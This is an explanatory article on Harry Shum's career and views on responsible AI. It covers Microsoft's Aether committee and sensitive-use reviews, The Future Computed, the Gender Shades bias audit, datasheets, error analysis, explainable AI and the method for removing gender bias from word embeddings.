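# Harry Shum on Responsible AI and AI Governance

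## Harry Shum's career and Microsoft's early work on AI ethics

Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang, 沈向洋), a computer scientist born in Nanjing in 1966, ran Microsoft's artificial intelligence (AI) and research group from 2016 until shortly before he left the company in early 2020. He now chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). His views on AI ethics and regulation are of interest mainly because of the positions he has held. At Microsoft, he led thousands of engineers and researchers while the company was working out what ethical checks its AI products should have to pass. Since 2020, he has addressed the same questions from Chinese and Hong Kong institutions, in university lectures and at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

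### From computer vision to the AI and Research group

Shum's field is computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with interpreting images. He finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and joined Microsoft Research the same year. In a 2018 speech, he told University of Washington students that when he graduated, people could not find good jobs in AI "because AI was not yet working" (GeekWire, 2018).

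Shum moved to Beijing in 1998 as a founding member of Microsoft Research China, later renamed Microsoft Research Asia, according to the University of Hong Kong's short profile *Harry Shum*. The lab opened that year, but Tsinghua University's *沈向洋双聘教授聘任仪式暨“春风讲堂”系列讲座第四讲* (2020), the notice of a lecture he gave there, dates his move to 1999. He stayed at the lab for nine years and rose from researcher to managing director. From 2007 to 2013 he was responsible for product development at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Heung-Yeung (Harry) Shum FREng*, and in 2013 he became an executive vice president in charge of technology and research.

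On 29 September 2016, Microsoft put Shum in charge of a new AI and Research Group, which combined its research labs with the engineers working on AI products. Microsoft (2016) said the group had more than 5,000 people. The often-repeated figure of about 7,500 comes from a July 2017 post that Shum signed on Microsoft's blog. He described the group as also including Bing, the voice assistant Cortana and the machine-learning service Azure Machine Learning.

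That post is an early public statement of his views on AI ethics. He wrote that people who use AI tools should be able to understand how they work and what data they rely on, and that AI advances should be "as inclusive and unbiased as possible". But he also wrote that Microsoft could not, and did not want to, "put the brakes on this speed of progress". In the 2018 speech he noted that many people worried about job losses or robots taking over, but said his own concern was bias in AI systems. He called it a problem "that technology alone can't solve", because the data reflect the prejudices of the society that produced them.

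Shum's direct authority over products had limits. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reorganised the company's engineering, as he explained in *Satya Nadella email to employees* (2018). Shum kept AI and Research, but Nadella placed the speech, vision and AI platform teams under another executive, Scott Guthrie, with instructions to take guidance from Shum on AI. From then on, much of the AI that Microsoft offered to other businesses came from teams that did not report to Shum.

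Shum left Microsoft in February 2020. South China University of Technology's staff profile, *SHEN Xiangyang*, dates the end of his vice presidency to 2019, probably because news of his successor came out that November. Tsinghua University in Beijing made him a joint professor at its Institute for Advanced Study on 5 March 2020, and he gave an online lecture on engineering and AI ethics the same day. He also founded the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) in 2020, according to *International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA)* (2021) on the Shenzhen government site 河套网. IDEA is a research institute for AI and the digital economy in Shenzhen. It names him as its founder and chairman on its conference site, and the South China University of Technology still listed him as both in November 2025.

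Shum currently chairs the HKUST council. The university announced his first three-year term from 6 March 2023 and later welcomed his reappointment for another three years from 6 March 2026. *世界頂尖大學校長論壇開幕* (2026), from the Hong Kong government's news service, lists him as chairman among the speakers at a forum of university presidents on 4 November 2026.

Shum has never spoken on AI ethics as an outside critic in the United States or China, which matters when interpreting his views. At Microsoft he was a senior executive of a company that sold AI. Hong Kong's chief executive appoints the HKUST chairman, and a district government in Shenzhen helps organise IDEA's annual conference. When he was reappointed at HKUST, Shum spoke of supporting Hong Kong's alignment with China's 15th Five-Year Plan. None of this shows that he shaped his views to suit anyone.

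### Responsible AI, AI governance and self-regulation

Responsible AI is the practice of designing, testing and releasing AI systems so that they meet stated ethical standards. Microsoft published its standards in 2018 as six principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability) in *The Future Computed*, a book written by Smith's and Shum's teams with a foreword by the two men. Because the principles are abstract, the practice consists of turning them into things an engineer can do. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) describes one result, the Transparency Note. In this document, which falls between marketing and a technical manual, Microsoft explains an AI system's purpose, capabilities and limits so that customers can judge when to use it. Microsoft wrote the first one for its face recognition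 service.

AI governance is wider, covering the rules, institutions and procedures, inside companies and in law, that determine how AI may be built and used. In *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance* (2022), Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft computer scientist who became the company's chief scientific officer, sorted it by who makes the rules: companies that regulate themselves, professional and standards bodies, legislatures and their agencies, and governments acting together through treaties and looser understandings.

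Work on faked images and video moved across several of these levels. Microsoft concluded internally that software for detecting AI-generated media would fail, so from 2019 its researchers worked instead on certifying where a genuine file came from and what changes people had made to it. Microsoft took the idea to the BBC and the New York Times, and then into a coalition with Adobe, Arm, Intel and others, which released an open technical standard in January 2022. By mid-2022, Horvitz could also cite a bill on deepfakes in the US Congress.

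Self-regulation means that companies voluntarily set and enforce their own rules. In the clearest case from Shum's years, a California police department wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and patrol-car dashboard cameras. Microsoft reviewed the request, judged the use premature and turned down the deal. Microsoft says it had ruled out this use as early as 2018.

The case partly supports self-regulation. Microsoft gave up a sale on principle, and it could act before any legislature did. But its refusal did not bind other suppliers, so the police department could still ask one of them. The review led Microsoft to a similar conclusion, that facial recognition needed a public debate and new laws.

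### Who founded Aether, and when

The police request went through a review process that began in Aether ("AI and ethics in engineering and research"), Microsoft's internal committee advising on ethics in the development and release of AI. Accounts of Aether's origin conflict on points that directly concern Shum.

According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz founded the committee with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and has chaired it. That account does not mention Shum. But in his March 2018 email to Microsoft's staff, Nadella wrote that "Harry and Brad Smith have established" the committee. Three months later, GeekWire reported that Shum and Smith led it. When Horvitz put Nadella's sentence on a slide in 2022, he replaced the two names with "[we]".

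The evidence favours Horvitz and Smith as the founders. That version comes partly from Horvitz, so it calls for some caution, but press coverage from the time of the launch supports its main point. In July 2017 the business news site Xconomy reported, in *Microsoft Paints Picture of Helpful A.I., Deployed to Benefit Humans*, that Horvitz would lead the new ethics panel and that it would report directly to Nadella. The article was largely about Shum but did not mention any role for him on the panel. It also placed Horvitz's AI lab inside Shum's group. The most likely explanation for Nadella's wording is that he was naming the two top executives who answered for the committee to the rest of the company. On that reading, Shum did not found Aether but was a senior backer who contributed to its standing.

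Sources also date the committee to either 2016 or 2017. Horvitz and Smith set it up in 2016, according to Horvitz's website and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a 2020 company paper. Its first year of work was 2017, and Microsoft made it public that year. Horvitz (2017) wrote that July, in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, that the company had "recently announced" it. Owen Larter, a Microsoft policy director, listed it as established in 2017 on a timeline slide in *Emerging trends and considerations on how to govern AI*, a date that fits the announcement better than the founding.

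### What the committee could and could not decide

Aether advised Nadella and Microsoft's senior leadership. Its members came from every division of the company and had expertise in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. Smaller teams did much of the work, focusing on subjects such as bias and fairness, the explanation of AI decisions, reliability and safety, and how people and AI systems interact. Some of these teams also built software, such as Fairlearn, a tool for measuring and reducing unfair differences in how a model treats groups of people.

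The working group with the most direct influence on products dealt with what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. In 2017 it proposed a test for deciding which projects needed special scrutiny before release. A proposed product or service counted as sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing serious physical or psychological injury to a person;
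- affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as immigration status, or access to credit, a job, housing or health care;
- restricting human rights, including privacy, free expression and freedom of movement.

The test covers misuse as well as intended use, so a team could not avoid review by saying its product was meant for a harmless purpose. According to Horvitz's website, the criteria have been remarkably stable since then.

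A project that met the test went to a review committee. Its members studied the case in detail, consulted earlier decisions as precedent, and wrote guidance for the product team. They could also hold a product back. Hard or novel cases went to the full Aether committee for discussion. If a question remained unresolved, Aether took it to Microsoft's senior leadership with a summary of the case, often with several options and the advantages and drawbacks of each.

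In its training material on responsible AI, Microsoft describes the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters. Aether advised these executives and could slow a project, attach conditions to it or argue for dropping it, but it could not overrule them. Its reviews did lead Microsoft to decline or restrict some customer contracts. Microsoft's descriptions of Aether's membership mention no one from outside the company, so the people who judged a product's risks were colleagues of those who wanted to sell it.

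Restricting a product was often the more practical result. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice generates a realistic synthetic voice from a small amount of recorded speech, which is useful for legitimate products but also for fraud and impersonation. After a sensitive-uses review, the company kept selling the service but limited who could use it. Customers must apply, wait for Microsoft to review the application, and commit to its responsible AI principles.

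### The Office of Responsible AI

By 2019 Aether was both giving advice and reviewing sensitive uses of AI. That year it helped form the Office of Responsible AI to take over the reviews, and the office made them more formal. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead the office. Microsoft gave it four functions: to set company-wide rules and assign responsibilities, to help employees and customers adopt the rules, to manage the review of sensitive cases, and to work on public policy, including new laws.

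Aether kept its advisory role and turned to newer technology. After Shum's time, one of its studies examined GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code, before the tool's general release. The study group found that Copilot could introduce security flaws, leak information and produce offensive content, and that programmers might rely on it too much. The study led to more than 30 requests, followed by new safety features and intensive monitoring.

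Shum left Microsoft early in this change, which limits how much credit he can get for the later system. Microsoft set up the office in 2019, his last full year at the company, and that autumn issued staff the first version of the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for applying the six principles. In 2020, it introduced mandatory training, which reached more than 145,000 employees, and formed a dedicated engineering group to build tools for the rules.

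Microsoft counted more than 200 sensitive-use reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, or roughly 11 a month. It did not report how many ended in refusal or restrictions, so the count is evidence that the procedure was in use but gives little indication of how strict it was. Microsoft also tried out the first version of the Standard with ten engineering groups and two teams that dealt with customers. The participants liked the examples of how ethical problems arise but struggled with how open-ended the rules were. They asked for more concrete requirements, more tools and a closer fit with the way they already built software.

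## The Future Computed and ethics checks for products, 2018 to 2019

*The Future Computed* appeared in January 2018 and is the most detailed treatment of AI ethics and law to carry Shum's name from his Microsoft years. His own part in it was small. Smith and Shum explained on Microsoft's blog that their teams wrote everything except the foreword, and the acknowledgements thank 38 people, including Horvitz. The foreword is therefore evidence of what Shum was willing to say jointly with Smith, Microsoft's chief lawyer, while the chapters are evidence of the company's position. Most of the foreword's ideas can't be traced to one man or the other.

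### The foreword's argument

Smith and Shum used the history of privacy law as a guide to how AI law would develop. They recalled that full-time privacy lawyers were hard to find in 1998. By 2018 the field's main professional association had over 20,000 members in 83 countries, and more than 100 countries had data protection agencies. They thought AI law was about where privacy law had been in 1998, and they took it for granted that there would be AI lawyers by 2038. They were less sure how AI law should develop, and how fast.

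Smith and Shum set out an order of events for regulating AI, which they credited to people they worked with. AI has to mature before anyone can write rules to govern it. Society then has to agree on the principles and values that should apply, and best practices for living up to them come next. After that, governments are likely to be in a better position to make binding rules. Smith and Shum expected this to take more than a couple of years and almost certainly less than two decades.

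Smith and Shum thought AI would need laws as well as best practices. They called the idea that the industry could manage with ethical principles and had no real need for regulators "unrealistic and even misguided", because some people will use any new technology to do harm. The postal service led to mail fraud, the telegraph to wire fraud, and the internet to fraud on a global scale. This is a good argument for laws against the criminal use of AI, but a much weaker one for laws that bind companies like Microsoft, which is what critics of self-regulation mostly want. On that point, they wrote only that questions about acceptable uses of AI would also need new laws.

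Smith and Shum closed the foreword by calling for broader education. They wrote that the people who create AI know best how it works but do not necessarily know what role it should play in society. They argued that the humanities and social sciences will matter more as computers behave more like humans. They wanted every engineer to learn more about the liberal arts and every liberal arts student to learn more about engineering. They offered themselves as an example, since one had trained in computer science and the other had started in the liberal arts.

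### Six principles and a loan decision

Microsoft's teams explained the six principles in chapter 2. Fairness means that a system should make the same recommendation for people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications. Reliability and safety means that it should keep working as intended in unexpected conditions and under attack. Their example is a research system that learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other people. The pattern was real, but hospitals had caused it by treating those patients faster and more thoroughly. A hospital that followed the system might have turned them away.

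The privacy and security principle covers compliance with privacy law and protection against theft. The teams argued, partly on practical grounds, that people will not share the data AI needs unless they trust whoever holds it. Inclusiveness means designing for everyone who might use a system, including the roughly 1 billion people with disabilities.

Transparency and accountability support the other four principles. The teams thought publishing an algorithm rarely helps, because nobody can look at a deep neural network and see what patterns it has found. They preferred clear descriptions of how a system works and, where possible, simpler models. Accountability means that the people who design and deploy a system are answerable for how it operates, with guidance from internal review boards.

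The chapter's loan example is about how people use a prediction. Suppose a model accurately gives applicants a 70% risk of default. Of 100 such applicants, 70 will default and 30 will repay. A loan officer who takes the score to mean "bad credit risk" and refuses all 100 turns away the 30 who would have repaid. The teams' remedy was to train staff to understand the score. The example is odd, since few lenders could afford a 70% default rate however well their staff understood it. Their hiring example is stronger. A tool trained on employment records may learn that most software developers are men and then favour male applicants. A lender whose records reflect past discrimination would have the same problem.

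The teams proposed that makers of AI systems should be liable for harm caused by unreasonable practices. Under this negligence standard, which already applied to software, liability depends on whether the maker took reasonable care. CU Times, a trade publication for credit unions, gave the example of a self-driving car program set up unsafely.

Suppose the vendor of the bank's lending model never compared the model's errors between groups of applicants, and the model wrongly marked down many creditworthy people from one group. Under negligence law, those people could argue that a reasonable vendor would have made the comparison. A vendor that had made it, corrected what it found and warned the bank about the model's remaining limits would probably owe nothing, even if some applicants still lost out.

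Microsoft's teams favoured this standard because it rewards careful conduct without discouraging useful products. But it requires the applicant to prove what the vendor failed to do, when the vendor holds most of the evidence. Courts also consider industry custom when deciding what is reasonable. If events followed the foreword's order, companies would therefore help write the best practices that courts later used to judge them.

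### Principles first, law later

The drawback of putting principles first is that companies keep selling AI systems before binding rules exist. In December 2018 the AI Now Institute at New York University, a research group that included Microsoft and Google employees, was already arguing that government agencies needed more power to "oversee, audit, and monitor" AI. According to MIT Technology Review, it also called for "stringent regulation" of face recognition.

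Smith and Shum had acknowledged that laws adopted before anyone understood the issues could stifle AI, but they wrote that waiting two decades before starting would also be a mistake. Chapter 2 of *The Future Computed* adds that existing laws on privacy, credit, employment and car safety already covered AI systems.

This is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides when the technology is mature enough or the consensus wide enough, and a company that gains from waiting can always say it is too early. The privacy precedent is not very reassuring either. Chapter 2 traces it from a US government report that set out basic principles in 1973 to the European Union's Data Protection Directive in 1995. That took 22 years, and the United States ended up with separate laws for separate sectors.

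The EU at first followed roughly the order in the foreword. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. But the technology kept changing while the Act was still a draft, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

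The Act relies on technical standards to spell out its requirements for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these requirements, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

The Act's bans on certain uses took effect earlier, in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), published in September, describes the Act as "moving into enforcement" and notes continuing uncertainty about its interpretation and timing. Microsoft, which in 2018 had adopted this kind of transparency as a voluntary principle, has published a summary of the training data for its image generator MAI-Image-1 to meet the Act's transparency obligations.

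China, which had also published ethical principles in 2019, moved faster. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, while the technology was still immature. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must use lawfully obtained training data, take steps against discrimination and keep out prohibited content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. The government prescribed values in the measures instead of waiting for a consensus on them, requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values". China has since added mandatory labels for AI-generated content, from September 2025, and an article on AI in its Cybersecurity Law, from January 2026.

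The foreword's timescale has held up, although a range of two to twenty years was wide enough that it probably would. Its order, in which AI matures and best practice develops before law, has held up less well. The EU's trouble with standards is some evidence that law works badly when it comes before best practice. But the idea that AI must mature first looks wrong, because AI has changed so much since 2018 that a government waiting for it to settle down would still be waiting.

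### An oath for coders

In the foreword, Smith and Shum asked whether there could be a Hippocratic oath for coders, like the one for doctors, and answered, "That could make sense." The idea is one of the foreword's most discussed, though it takes up only two sentences. Smith soon went further. During a visit to Singapore in 2018, he said that Microsoft had started to call for such an oath and that students around the world were designing their own versions, according to Microsoft's *Technology, ethics and the law*. The foreword commits Shum only to the more cautious wording.

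Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, came across the idea in the book and wrote a version of the oath in March 2018. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* quotes parts of it. Practitioners promise to prevent harm whenever they can, to avoid playing God, and to remember that their software may affect a person's "freedom, family, or economic stability". Etzioni suggested that universities require students to recite it before graduating.

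A graduate who breaks the oath faces no penalty. A doctor who harms patients can lose the licence to practise, whether or not they took an oath. According to Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, most medical schools do not now require the Hippocratic oath. Software engineers generally need no licence, so no professional body could bar them from practising. Smith made a similar point about ethics in general in Singapore, saying that if the world agrees on ethics and does nothing else, "only ethical people will design AI systems ethically".

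One response is to create the missing body. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, argues that the main problem is the engineers who create AI, not the technology. She proposes licensing them and requiring ethical standards like those for doctors, lawyers and accountants, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. Licensing would answer the objection, but it is a much bigger undertaking than anything Smith and Shum suggested. Voluntary oaths also still exist, such as the University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft that invites signatures.

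### Bias tests before release

Shum's own proposal applied to products rather than engineers. In an Axios interview with both men, *Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, the reporter asked how fair the algorithms were that already helped to decide on loans, jobs and parole. Shum replied that existing algorithms contained a lot of unintended bias from the data, the model and the training. He wanted "shipping criteria", meaning tests that an AI system would have to pass before Microsoft released it, as the company already had for accessibility. "But we're not there yet," he said, and he did not think anyone had the solution.

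The next month, an outside audit showed what the lack of such tests could mean. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They built a test set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran the software on it in April and May 2017. The error rates, in per cent, were:

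| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft had the best overall result in the audit, but its software misclassified the gender of about one in five darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs do not fully explain the gap, because the South African pictures were consistent in quality and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women. The audit covered only gender classification, so its figures do not measure how often face recognition mistakes one person for another.

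The results also show how a test like Shum's could fail. A company that looked only at the overall figure would have seen almost 94% accuracy. Breaking the results down would have helped only if the test set contained enough people from each group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru checked two existing sets of face images and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first.

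Microsoft announced a correction in June 2018. The product team had expanded its training and test data, collected new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The company said it had cut error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women, but it did not give the remaining error rates.

A follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies' software as of August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's rate must therefore have fallen from 20.8% to about 3% or less. This shows that the problem could be fixed quickly, but Microsoft had been selling the software with this flaw, and the announcement came only after outsiders had published the error rates.

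### The promise at EmTech Digital

Shum told MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference in San Francisco on 25 March 2019 that Microsoft would "one day very soon" add an AI ethics review to the checklist of privacy, security and accessibility audits that products had to pass before release. He said the industry needed at this stage to "engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology". The proposal was wider than the one he had described to Axios, which was about bias, and firmer, since he now presented it as something Microsoft was going to do.

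According to MIT Technology Review, Shum said in the speech that the industry had already failed to anticipate flaws in its technology and troubling uses of it. The reporter then lists examples without attributing them to Shum: face recognition that works badly on dark skin, China's use of it to monitor Uighurs, a fatal accident with an Uber self-driving car, and unsafe cancer advice from IBM's Watson. The article is therefore not evidence that he criticised Chinese surveillance. He did talk about Microsoft's face recognition, which he said the company had improved by adding altered photographs with more varied skin colours, eyebrows and lighting.

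Another report of the speech, *Microsoft will be adding AI ethics to its standard checklist for product release* (Boyle, 2019), describes different concerns. Shum said that as AI got better at analysing emotions, conversations and writing, it could lead to more propaganda and misinformation and deeper intrusions into privacy.

In the reporter's paraphrase, Shum also acknowledged that self-regulation would not be enough. His quoted words are milder. He said that technology alone could not solve these problems, that academia and industry had to cooperate, and that consumers needed to learn where the content they saw came from. He did not mention legislation in the quoted passages, and the clearest evidence that he wanted new laws is still the foreword he signed with Smith.

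In the question session, someone pressed Shum on military contracts. Microsoft employees had recently petitioned the company to end a contract to supply augmented reality technology to the US military, and Nadella had refused. Shum answered that Microsoft "absolutely will" supply its technology to the government and the armed forces, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's big challenge* (2019). The episode shows another weakness of a coders' oath, which is that engineers can object to a project on ethical grounds but their employer decides whether it goes ahead.

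### What the release review became

The first version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard followed that autumn. Microsoft updated it in 2022, wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023, and rebuilt it over the past year. Some of the new rules apply to every AI model, platform service or application the company develops, while others apply only in particular situations, such as when a system can act on its own as an agent or hold open-ended, personal conversations with users.

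A release review now begins with a short set of factual questions, according to Microsoft's 2026 report. An internal tool uses the answers to direct the product team to the requirements that fit the level of risk. Before release, reviewers check that the team has identified and measured the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level. Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 such reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

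Sensitive uses still go through a separate review. Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases in the same 12 months, about 38 a month, up from roughly 11 a month in 2019 and 2020. More than 30% of the 450 involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. Like the earlier count, these figures do not show how strict the reviews were.

Microsoft has therefore largely kept Shum's promise of an ethics step before release, at least for generative AI and sensitive uses. The bias test he described to Axios is now a small part of that step. Microsoft tracks dozens of risks, and its central testing platform includes benchmarks for the fair representation of people, hazardous content, AI companionship and biology research. The developers of its MAI-Image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks.

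## The lectures on engineering responsible AI, 2020 to 2022

Within weeks of leaving Microsoft, Shum presented the company's work on AI ethics to students in a lecture called "Engineering Responsible AI". He gave it online for Tsinghua University on 5 March 2020, speaking from Seattle, and again for Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) on 25 January 2022. He argued that "principles alone are no longer enough" and that industry, academia and government had to turn them into practice.

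Only abstracts, short university notices and press reports of these lectures are available. The best guide to what Shum probably said is a transcript of a similar talk in *Explaining AI* (Shum, 2020), which the venture capital firm a16z posted that January. The transcript describes him as still running AI and research at Microsoft.

### Two versions of the abstract

The abstract in Tsinghua University's *Engineering Responsible AI* (2020) lists four Microsoft efforts: researching explainable AI, borrowing datasheets and checklists from other industries, running an internal ethics committee (Aether), and exchanging best practices with other companies through the Partnership on AI. The later abstract, in PolyU's *Distinguished Speaker Series*, keeps explainable AI but replaces the other three with technical methods for analysing biased errors and removing bias from word embeddings. HKUST's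 undated lecture announcement, *Engineering Responsible AI*, has the same text as PolyU's abstract.

The lectures themselves probably differed less than this suggests. Shum explained bias in word embeddings in the January 2020 talk, and PolyU's short report on the later lecture, *Distinguished Speaker Series* (2022), mentions the responsibilities of industry, academia and government.

Shum also narrowed a claim about progress. In 2020 he described AI as "fast approaching human parity" in many areas, including speech, vision, language and knowledge. By 2022 he was making this claim about many tasks "on many benchmark data sets", and he had dropped knowledge from the list. The second wording is more accurate. In January 2020, for example, he cited a speech recognition system with a 5.1% error rate, compared with 5.2% for professional transcribers, but that result covered only one standard set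 of recorded phone calls.

Both abstracts call for government action, but every example in them is something companies can do voluntarily. In the foreword they signed in 2018, Shum and Smith had gone further and said that AI would need new laws.

### Datasheets and checklists

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the data behind AI models. They did much of the research at Microsoft. Their questions fall into seven groups:

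- motivation: why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid;
- composition: what it contains, what is missing, whether it is a representative sample, and which groups of people it covers;
- collection: how and when the makers got the data, what they paid the people who gathered it, and whether the people in it consented;
- processing: how the makers cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the originals;
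- uses: what people have done with the dataset and what they should not do with it;
- distribution: who may have it, and under what licence;
- maintenance: who corrects errors and how users learn of changes.

Gebru and her colleagues recommended that the makers read all the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change their plans, and answer them as they worked. They opposed automating this because they wanted the makers to think about what they were doing.

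The researchers also tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

A datasheet could have helped with the face recognition problem that *Gender Shades* exposed by warning users that a set of face images included few darker-skinned women. But a dataset's makers can report such a gap only if they know about it, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that makers often lack demographic information, especially for data taken from websites. Users also can't tell from a datasheet alone whether its contents are true.

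The idea is still in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes additional questions about security, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset before adding it to their registries.

Checklists are for the team that builds the AI system. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) started from the same complaint as Shum, that published principles are too abstract to apply. They warned that people may misuse checklists that do not fit their needs, so they designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners.

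A team using the *AI Fairness Checklist* has to consider who has a stake in the system, which demographic groups these people belong to, and which standards or regulations apply. It also has to consider overlapping groups. In the *Gender Shades* audit, separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would both have hidden how badly Microsoft's software did on darker-skinned women.

A checklist does little if people have no time or reason to use it properly. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), citing several earlier studies, notes that practitioners may misuse or ignore tools that do not fit their workflows and their organisation's incentives.

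### How error analysis finds the failures

Error analysis means looking for groups on which a model performs much worse than it does overall. Microsoft says its tool for this, also called Error Analysis, began in 2018 as a joint project of its research division and Aether. The company later released the tool as open source.

Suppose a lending model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 past applications, an error rate of 10%. The tool builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the applications into groups with higher and lower error rates. The first split might show 60 mistakes among 200 self-employed applicants (30%) and 40 among the other 800 (5%). A second might show that 30 of those 60 mistakes involve 50 self-employed applicants under age 30. The model would then be wrong about 60% of this group, which accounts for 5% of applications but 30% of the errors.

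Developers can also pick the features themselves and view the error rates as a heatmap. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reported that this view relies on the user's own ideas about which features matter. Once developers have found a group with a high error rate, they examine its data and the model's behaviour to work out the cause.

The method is useful because it can find groups that nobody thought to check. But it can only split the data by recorded features, so if the lender never recorded ethnicity, the tree cannot show directly that the model performs poorly for one ethnic group.

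### Explainable AI

Shum linked error analysis to explainable AI, the attempt to make a model's decisions understandable to people. In his January talk, he gave three reasons for wanting it. First, AI is a tool for helping people do a better job. Second, people need to know whether to trust it, since a poor film recommendation is probably harmless but a wrong medical diagnosis can be deadly. Third, developers need to find out where a model's errors and biases come from to improve it.

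He said researchers can either start with a simple model that people understand and make it more accurate, or start with an accurate but opaque model and explain its individual decisions. Most work in the field, he said, followed the second approach.

Huanqiu's *要取信于人 AI得打开决策“黑箱”*, an article from Science and Technology Daily, mixes the Tsinghua lecture with an interview and other experts' comments. It illustrates the second approach with a model that predicts a patient has flu and an explanation method that assigns a weight to each symptom. Headache counts strongly towards flu and sneezing less so, while the absence of tiredness counts against it. A doctor can compare these weighted symptoms with the patient's condition, which is more useful than seeing only "90% probability". The weights show only what influenced the prediction, which could still be wrong.

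In another method, Distill-and-Compare, researchers train a transparent "student" model to imitate the opaque one, then compare the student with real outcomes. The method doesn't require access to the original model's internals, so it suits proprietary systems.

The same article quotes Shum as saying that explaining how a system works will probably damage users' trust. This is probably an editing or translation error, because in the next sentence he says that such information helps people notice bias and mistakes, and the passage then repeats points from chapter 2 of *The Future Computed*.

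Shum's position on unexplained decisions was firmer in January than in March. In the January a16z talk, he said we "cannot accept" a future in which AI makes decisions that we cannot explain. In March, he ended his Tsinghua lecture by asking whether we can accept it, according to *AI research opens new opportunities* (Wang, 2020), a China Daily report that put the online audience at more than 700,000. The January position is hard to reconcile with the products of the time, since companies were already widely using deep neural networks that nobody could fully explain.

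### Removing gender bias from word embeddings

In the January talk, Shum introduced the topic of bias with a Microsoft system that guessed people's jobs from short biographies, choosing among 27 titles. It classified one woman, a philanthropist, as a teacher. When the pronouns in her biography changed from "she" and "her" to "he" and "his", it classified her as an attorney.

He used word embeddings to explain where such bias comes from. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program learns from large amounts of text. Related words have similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic on an embedding trained on Google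 News turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

Shum's remedy was to plot words with "she" at the top and "he" at the bottom, then "squash the vertical axis". He credited a paper that "we" had written but did not name it. The idea matches the method of Bolukbasi and his colleagues, a group of five that did not include Shum. Four of them worked at Microsoft Research.

The first of the method's three steps is to find the gender direction. The researchers took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", calculated the difference within each pair, and found the single direction that best accounts for all ten. This direction, g, is a vector of length 1.

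The second step, neutralising, applies to words that should have no gender, such as "programmer". The projection of a word w on g is w·g, which is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the products. The method subtracts this part and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The third step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "woman" and "man". Let μ be the average of the two vectors, and let ν = μ − (μ·g)g be that average without its gender part. If g points towards the female words, the new vectors are:

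woman′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

man′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The two words now differ only in gender, and by equal amounts in opposite directions.

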